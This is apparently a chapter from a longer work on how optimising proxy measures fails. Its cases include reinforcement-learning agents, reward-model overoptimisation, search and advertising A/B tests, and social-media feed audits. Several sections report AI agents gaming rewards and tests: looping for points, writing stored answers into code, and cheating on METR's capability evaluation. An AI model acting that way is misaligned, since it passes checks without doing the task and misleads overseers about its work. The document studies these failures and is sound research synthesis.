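The theorems describe conditions under which a proxy can fail, but they do not show whether trained systems find the policies that make it fail. To test this, researchers train a system on a proxy and measure how well it does on the true goal with a second score that the system never receives. They can then plot one score against the other as optimisation gets stronger. They use games, simulators and programming tasks because these let someone write down the true goal or build a stand-in for it.

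Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (usually called an agent) tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward.

### A boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

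In a boat-racing game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. The highest-scoring policy was therefore unacceptable, and a better optimiser would have had no reason to return to the race. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but it could not be detected from the score alone.

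DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that helps an agent learn to reach a distant goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless each one equals, roughly, the change in some measure of progress, so that a boat returning to where it started loses whatever reward it gained.

### Stronger agents in a traffic simulator

The boat race involved one agent and one game. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the strength of the agents across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They built nine faulty proxies for these tasks and trained models of different sizes on each. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

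In the main traffic task, cars from a slip road join a busy motorway. The agent controls the acceleration of some cars, and the others imitate human drivers. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small models let the joining cars merge, which slowed the motorway cars slightly. Larger models stopped the joining cars from merging at all. The motorway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the joining cars were stuck on the slip road.

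A made-up example shows how average speed and average trip time can both rise. Suppose twenty cars are each driving 10 kilometres at 100 km/h while another car waits to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 90 km/h, each trip takes 6.7 minutes. If the agent instead holds it on the slip road for an hour, the average speed during that hour is about 95 km/h, because only one car in 21 is standing still, but the average trip takes at least 8.6 minutes.

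The traffic models abruptly stopped letting cars merge once they passed a certain size, so a researcher who extrapolated from the smaller models would have missed the change. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. True reward fell in five of their nine cases, and four of those involved a phase transition. Factors other than model size also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. That result seems inconsistent with the paper's summary, which lists the same proxy among the harmless ones.

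Proxy and true reward were usually strongly and positively correlated, even where optimising the proxy did harm. The slip-road case is a clear illustration, but it was the only exception among the environments tested. Its correlation was negative, so anybody who measured it would have had a warning.

Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true goal. In the epidemic simulator, the larger model imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the public sees any danger. In the insulin task, larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. That is worse for a patient who cannot afford the treatment, though many patients would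 choose the lower risk.

Some agents in the Atari game were rewarded for staying alive without shooting, and they exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level. By the as-specified test, this was a fault in the simulator. Fixing the bug would end this failure, whereas no such repair would have freed the car on the slip road.

That car's problem was also hard to detect automatically. Pan and colleagues tried three simple detectors, which compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. On the slip-road task, the detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

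### Curves of true against proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can safely optimise a chatbot against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called "gold". They used this model's comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised chatbots against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

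They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured the distance d that the chatbot's answers had moved from those of the original model. This distance is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

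Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The α term describes the gain from moving away from the original model, and the β term describes how that gain erodes as the distance grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and reaches zero about 2.7 times further out. (Gao and colleagues note that this second formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.)

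For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for a best-of-n system. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.90, and picking the best of 100 gives 1.18. The gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 1.16, although the chosen answer has the highest proxy score of them all.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well in tests with up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The measure of quality in that study was how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the new answers.

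The two terms correspond to mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors would not by itself lower the gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the chatbot's answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

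Making the chatbot larger did not make it over-optimise more. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The traffic experiment differed because its larger models discovered a policy that the smaller ones had not. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

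One of their examples also shows how much the results depend on the gold model. The chatbot was asked the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its best answer out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55, so the gold model scored a pothole higher than the right answer. The curves measure the loss between two reward models and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, leave out any further loss between the gold scores and what people want.

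### An exact true score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness by using a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action, such as using a software tool, based on ten features that include the user's role. A language model must explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and determine which features were responsible for each decision.

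The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on the exact score, then repeated the training with several degraded versions of the score. They tested the trained models on rules that were not used in training.

| Score used in training | True score at the end (0.731 at the start) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871, average of two runs | Explanations improved |
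| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.667 | The model named too many features |
| Did the model name the real reasons? (no penalty for extras) | 0.692 | The model named too many features |
| Is the decision right? | 0.714 | The proxy reached its maximum and learning nearly stopped |
| Exact score, but with some similar features merged | 0.825, average of two runs | Explanations improved |

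In the second row, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true score fell. In one late explanation, the model named eight features when three had decided the case. This proxy did not penalise extra features, and naming more of them made the list more likely to be sufficient. Under the proxy that checked only the decision, the model soon got the maximum score on almost everything, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

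Arunkumar and colleagues also checked each proxy before training by measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. The proxy for sufficient features did so 21% of the time. The proxy for correct decisions did no better than chance, yet it did less damage, so the error rate alone predicted the damage poorly. The damage also depended on whether the proxy overrated answers that the model could learn to give. In all ten replication runs, training on sufficient features left the true score lower than exact training did, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors, but the size of the damage did not replicate.

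An imperfect proxy does not always cause harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on the starting model and learning algorithm as well as the proxy. When harm occurs, it can begin early. In the ordinary reinforcement learning runs of *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the proxy reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, and true reward later collapsed.

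### Programs that pass tests without doing the task

Programmers check code by running tests. For a coding agent, passing the tests is a proxy for writing a program that does what the user asked. When an agent passes the tests without writing such a program, researchers call it reward hacking or cheating, though neither term necessarily implies intent.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle. The proxy was whether a test passed, and the true score was whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to game the test, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which gamed the test, before applying reinforcement learning. Afterwards, some gamed it in more than 96% of cases,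 while one, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly ever did. The bad examples were in the training data because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the same test.

Other studies test finished models, so they show the behaviour that training produced but not how it developed. Their main difficulty is telling an honest pass from a dishonest one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, 54% of another, and 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems. On a further set of short problems, stricter wording in the prompt cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%. These figures show how a model behaves when honest work cannot succeed, but they are weak evidence of how often it games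 ordinary tests.

Ordinary tasks produce lower rates. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that they wrote test answers directly into their code on 0 to 2.1% of 145 clearly stated problems. There were only nine ambiguous problems, and each agent did this on two to four of them (22 to 44%). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts and found rates from 0 to 13.9%. It compares a rate of 0.6% with one of 13.9% and associates the higher rate with reinforcement learning. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

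Such counts can also be too low. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), agents work in an environment with known shortcuts, and software records whether they use them. Every recorded case is genuine, but an agent that exploits some other weakness is classed as honest.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on two sets of tests for 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as a user would. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test. The gap between visible and hidden results tended to be wider on larger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

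Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that builds each part of a database correctly but fails to connect them may lack the skill, and they also found that deliberate exploits were rare. One case does pass the better-optimisation test. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. It first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that reproduced stored answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the second program because its visible score was higher.

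The studies seem to disagree about capability, probably because their tasks differ. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed tests more, though newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Greater skill helps an agent write a real database, but it doesn't let the agent honestly satisfy contradictory instructions. The higher hacking rates on harder tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* fit this explanation.

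### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's *time horizon*. This is the time a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

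| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says this did not change its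 conclusions.

METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the cheating rate. Each rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, as the drop from 92% to 1% in *ImpossibleBench* also showed.

### Where nobody holds the true score

A company running a live service sees only part of what these researchers saw. Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to tell that a chatbot had passed its peak, because the proxy score kept rising on both sides of it. OpenAI had no gold score for the 2025 ChatGPT update covered in a later section, and a delivery firm has none for its dispatcher.

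The experiments also can't be used to estimate how many deployed systems are failing. Pan and colleagues chose their proxies because they were faulty, so the rate of five failures out of nine reflects that selection. A firm can't apply the experimental numbers to its own system either. The α and β of a chatbot have no known equivalent in a delivery network, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not reproduce the size of the damage even across similar language models.

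Live services also change in ways that most of the experiments leave out. A simulated driver on a slip road cannot complain to the road authority or choose another route. In a real service, complaints might lead the operator to intervene long before the optimiser reached its worst policy. People can also make the failure worse by adapting to the proxy, as some video makers do by padding their videos.

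A company can get some evidence about the true goal by having people check samples, but their approval is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. More reviewers judging it from the same angle would have made the same mistake.

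## Randomised tests on live services: search, advertising and social feeds

A company that runs a live service has no exact score for what its users want, but it can compare groups of users. In an *A/B test*, it randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets a changed version of the service, or a control group, which keeps the existing one. It measures both groups over the same period. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the change.

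A randomised test can expose a bad proxy only if someone also measures an outcome closer to the purpose. Suppose the meal firm tossed a coin each evening to choose between even-handed and near-first dispatch. If it looked only at average delivery time, it would adopt near-first, and the randomisation would make it more confident in the wrong decision. If it also recorded the longest wait, it would see the harm to the estate.

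### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made share of all search queries and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so by those measures the bug looked like a large improvement.

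Poor search results caused both increases. People who did not find what they wanted had to search again in different words. The advertisements also looked more useful beside bad results, so people clicked on them more often. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

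queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change is good. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean either that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to go down, but only if people complete their tasks. They call sessions per user the key metric to increase, because satisfied people come back more often. They would have preferred to count tasks, but had no good way to identify them.

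Some invented numbers show how the total can hide the damage.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bug | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Soon after | 100 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2,254 |
| Much later | 100 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 1,955 |

Soon after the bug appears, total queries are up 12.7%, although the service is worse and people already visit slightly less often. If queries per session stay at 2.3, sessions per user must fall by 13% before the total drops below its old level. A company that watched only the total would notice the problem only after losing a good part of its business.

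The bug was an infrastructure fault by the as-specified test, because the poor results would have disappeared if the ranking program had worked as its engineers intended. But it registered as a success, which is unusual for a fault and made it harder to detect. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) reports that Bing ran over 250 experiments on a typical day. Software e-mailed the owners of experiments that were doing badly and shut down those with the most severe effects on key metrics. Such a system protects users only if the key metrics get worse when the service does. If Bing had relied on queries and revenue alone, nothing would have triggered the software to stop the experiment.

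Fixing the bug would also have left queries and revenue as the measures of success, and any other change that made the search results worse could have raised both. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend against using either queries or revenue alone to decide which changes to launch. Higher revenue can count in a change's favour if measures such as sessions per user do not suffer. Such measures are *guardrail metrics*, which a change must not worsen, however much it improves the main objective. The section on remedies discusses them further.

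In one experiment, Bing added extra links to advertisements so that people could go straight to the relevant part of an advertiser's site. Revenue rose, and Bing would have approved the change if it had measured only revenue. But measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the longer advertisements pushed the search results down the page. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per query to recover the space. According to Kohavi, the revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net effect on users.

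### Deliberately worse search results

Sessions per user is a better measure than total queries, but it responds slowly. Microsoft researchers found out how slowly by deliberately making a large commercial search engine worse for some of its users (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). The experiment included 2.2 million users and ran for 47 days in early 2011. The treatment group got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking program. For example, when people searched for "yahoo email", the control group saw the page they wanted at the top, while the treatment group saw Yahoo's home page, then a how-to article and an encyclopaedia entry.

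On the first day, queries per session were over 2% higher in the treatment group, a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to put down to chance. Sessions per user rose for three days and then began to fall, but the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Song and colleagues advise experimenters "not to celebrate too early". Anyone who stopped the test after three days would have seen the worse program ahead on both the misleading measure and the better one.

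The average effect was also very small, with people in the treatment group using the search engine on 0.3% fewer days than those in the control group. The test included 2.2 million users, enough to make this a clear result (p = 0.004, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a thousand). With a tenth as many users, the same difference would have had a test statistic of about 0.9, well below the 1.96 that researchers usually require.

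The average effect was small largely because many people never saw a badly ranked page. Almost every query returned a slightly different top ten, but the first three results, which get most of the clicks, often stayed the same. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 queries for which human assessors rated the treatment group's first three results as much worse. They followed roughly 5,000 people in each group who first typed one of these queries after the third week. Until then, the two groups had behaved alike. Within days, the treated users' daily sessions fell about 5% below the control group's, and later as much as 20% below.

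For about a week, these users typed more queries than the control group, and after that they typed fewer. They increasingly used the search engine for easy jobs, such as finding a site whose name they already knew. They did not abandon it, since the time between their first and last visits stayed the same. Song and colleagues suggest that people stopped trusting the search engine with difficult questions. A company that counted only its active users would have missed this loss almost completely.

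The share of successful queries, in which someone clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, fell as soon as the results got worse. Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a frequent user would search more or less in the following week. It was right 72% of the time when it used clicks, query lengths and other signs of satisfaction, but did little better than guessing when it used only the number of past sessions. Sessions per user can therefore be used to judge whether a change was good, while clicks and successful queries show sooner that something may be wrong.

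### Google's advertising experiments

Search companies face a similar delay when they decide how many advertisements to show. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) describes the quantity of advertising as an implicit price for free content. Showing more advertisements brings in money at once, but users may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this *ads blindness*, and its opposite, a growing willingness to click, *ads sightedness*.

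An ordinary A/B test does not measure ads blindness well, even if it runs for several months. The immediate effect of extra advertisements is usually much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the season and with other changes to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

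They solved this by adding a *post-period* after the test, in which both groups get identical treatment. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced during the test. The following invented example compares a control group that sees two advertisements per page with a treatment group that sees three.

| Group and time | Advertisements per page | Clicks per 100 advertisements | Clicks per 100 searches |
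|---|---|---|---|
| Control, throughout | 2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Treatment, first week | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Treatment, third month | 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Former treatment group, post-period | 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

A one-week test would show 35% more clicks. By the third month, users have become a third less willing to click, and pages with the extra advertisement get fewer clicks than the control group's pages with two. In the post-period, both groups see two advertisements, so the one-third lower click rate among users who had seen the extra one is due to the learned effect alone.

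The drawback is that nobody gets a result until the test is over. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group, which also saw three advertisements but consisted of different people each day. These people came from a large pool that nearly always saw the control version, so they had had no time to learn. In the example, a fresh group in the third month would still produce 13.5 clicks per 100 searches, against 9.0 for the people who had seen three advertisements all along. The researchers could make this comparison daily. (In practice they randomised cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser, and not people.)

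In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) applied the method to ten changes in the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. A typical study took about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien conclude that people became more or less willing to click depending on how relevant the earlier advertisements had been and how good the pages they linked to were.

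In response, Google altered its advertisement auction in 2011 so that each advertisement's long-term effect on users helped decide whether it appeared. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business. They accept that short tests might support the idea that more advertisements mean more money, but call the idea misguided in the long run.

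This is Google's own account of its success, though some of the checks behind it are strong. The researchers argue that the method was probably not just measuring a peculiarity of browsers that keep their cookies for months, because such a bias would be unlikely to follow the quality of the advertisements so closely. Their model worked less well for changes to the page's layout, and each three-month study gave it only one data point.

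Google also had a financial reason to act on the outcome the experiments measured, because annoyed users clicked on fewer advertisements and so brought in less revenue. The experiments would not have detected a harm that left people just as willing to click.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Social media companies commonly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, including replies, reposts and whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes. The company's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with a *chronological feed*, which shows the latest posts from the accounts they follow. Those tests did not show whether people wanted to see the posts that were ranked highly.

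Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the top ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts mixed together in random order. This was an audit, not an A/B test, because every participant rated posts from both feeds and nobody's everyday feed changed.

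The table gives the differences between the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from post to post. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average post in the engagement feed rated higher than about 68% of posts in the chronological one.

| Participants' ratings | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
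| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | not applicable | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | not applicable | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The results in the last row are mixed. Across all posts, people slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking, so it was not failing them in general. But they said they preferred the political posts in the chronological feed. The political posts chosen by the ranking were angrier and more hostile, and they made readers feel worse about the other political side.

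Readers' own politics could affect which posts they judged hostile, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the posts and got similar results. Other limits are harder to remove. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also covered only one period and could not show whether any change in feelings lasted longer than it took to rate a post.

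The ranking algorithm also influenced the chronological feed used for comparison, because people often follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write posts it favours. If this had already made the chronological feed angrier, the audit would underestimate the algorithm's full effect.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten posts that each person said they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer posts from the other side appeared. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and on this evidence, optimising for it may strengthen a reader's existing political views.

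A small change avoided most of that problem. When several posts had the same preference rating, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more posts from their own side. Both versions had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with access to every post might get different results. A later section covers broadly similar changes that Facebook and YouTube have made to their objectives.

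### Re-ranking feeds from outside

An audit can show which posts a ranking selects, but researchers have to change people's feeds to find out how the posts affect them. They can now do this without a company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the posts before they appear on screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as divisive. One experiment moved divisive posts much lower in the treatment group's feeds, and a parallel experiment showed its treatment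 group more of them. The changes lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study.

People who saw fewer divisive posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did. Both results were only just statistically significant. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey afterwards.

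Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, and suggest that any effect would be small, but their figures do not rule out a fairly large one. People who saw more divisive posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the 0.52% in their control group, though this difference could be due to chance. The study had enough participants to detect a change of about two degrees in feelings towards the other party, but its design did not guarantee the same precision for rare actions such as reposting.

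They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but divisive political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual explanation for hostile feeds, because an engagement ranking could increase people's exposure to divisive posts just by favouring political posts. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, the ranking favoured angrier posts even among political ones. The results do not directly contradict each other, since the studies defined their categories differently and took place more than a year apart, on a platform that had changed between them.

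The largest and longest of these experiments was *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Its 9,386 participants used the rankings for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Some rankings favoured compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down the feed. Others added news, posts that defied political stereotypes or posts likely to interest supporters of both parties.

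Averaged over all five rankings, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. That is a small change for one person, but Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the narrowing offsets roughly two and a half years of growth. The gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

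Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there. If so, X could have reduced hostility without losing any viewing time. But the result covers only people using a desktop browser, and X may have been aiming at something other than total time.

People in the experiment also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with added news and with posts that defied stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found significant effects on only three of their ten planned main outcomes, and none on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Adding news reduced hostility between parties but did not achieve its main purpose, which was to improve people's knowledge of the news.

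Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis includes the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. The last survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that drop-out differed between the groups, which makes bias in the comparison less likely, but people who stay for months may react differently from those who leave.

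### Null results and lasting effects

Earlier experiments were more reassuring. As Stray and colleagues recount, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election. Different experiments switched people to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarisation.

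Engagement ranking may have little effect on political attitudes, or it may have had a lasting effect that the experiments did not detect. They mainly tested removing part of the existing system from people who had used it for years, which would not necessarily undo such an effect.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. There were 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. Because some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

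Switching on the feed algorithm increased engagement. It also made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching it off had little effect on people's views. Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer by traditional news organisations. Some users began to follow the activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

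The shift in political priorities matters here because a test that recorded only engagement would have shown an improvement and missed the shift. Such a shift is not in itself a harm, whichever party it favours. The experiment is also a reason to be careful with the null results from Meta, although it does not prove that the same thing happened there. Facebook and Instagram are different services whose rankings may not have favoured the same kinds of account.

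Gauthier and colleagues also had a null result, finding no change in which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to change than a trial of several weeks allows. That is plausible, but the result is equally consistent with an algorithm that changes opinions on current issues and never affects party loyalty.

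### What short tests miss

Time is the most obvious limit. A three-day test of the degraded search engine would have led to the wrong conclusion, and Google's studies took months. Longer tests are expensive, and they keep half the participants on a service that may be worse. Companies can try to predict the long-term result from early signs, as Google did with the quality of its advertisements, but these predictions are themselves proxies, based only on the long studies the company has completed.

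Running a test for longer does not help measure effects on people outside it. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments that randomise users are not suited to measuring how advertisers or publishers respond. The feed experiments had a similar limit. Each participant saw a new ranking, but most of the people writing the posts did not know it existed and had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce hostility more than their experiment did, partly because people would adapt their posts to it, but they could not test this.

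A test on a small share of users can miss a failure that appears only after full launch. Suppose a video service tries ranking by viewing time on 1% of its users. Video makers would gain almost nothing by padding their videos, because 99% of the audience still gets the old ranking. In the test, people watch good videos for longer, so the service launches the new ranking for everyone. Video makers now gain from padding, and the videos get worse. Even if the company had kept a control group on the old ranking, that group would also see the padded videos, so comparing the two groups would not reveal how much worse the videos had become.

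## Audits of records: allocating health care, organs and grades

Few hospitals would allocate nurses or livers at random, so the evidence about systems that allocate them comes mainly from records. In an *audit*, researchers compare the scores that a system gave people with an outcome that its builders did not train it to predict. Hospitals already record much of what happens to their patients, so researchers can audit these systems without asking people for their opinions, as the Twitter audit did.

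The comparison is between people with the same score. Let R be the score, Y the outcome, and A and B two groups of people. The score treats the groups alike, as far as that outcome is concerned, if

E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

In other words, people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Statisticians call this *calibration*.

Ideally, researchers make the comparison twice, first with the label and then with an outcome closer to the purpose. If the groups differ on the label, the model predicts poorly for at least one of them, and better data might help. If they match on the label but differ on the second outcome, the model works as specified and the label is at fault. Together, the comparisons give direct evidence for the as-specified test, which otherwise depends on imagining a system without faults.

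### A risk score for extra care

Many American health systems run *care-management programmes*, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

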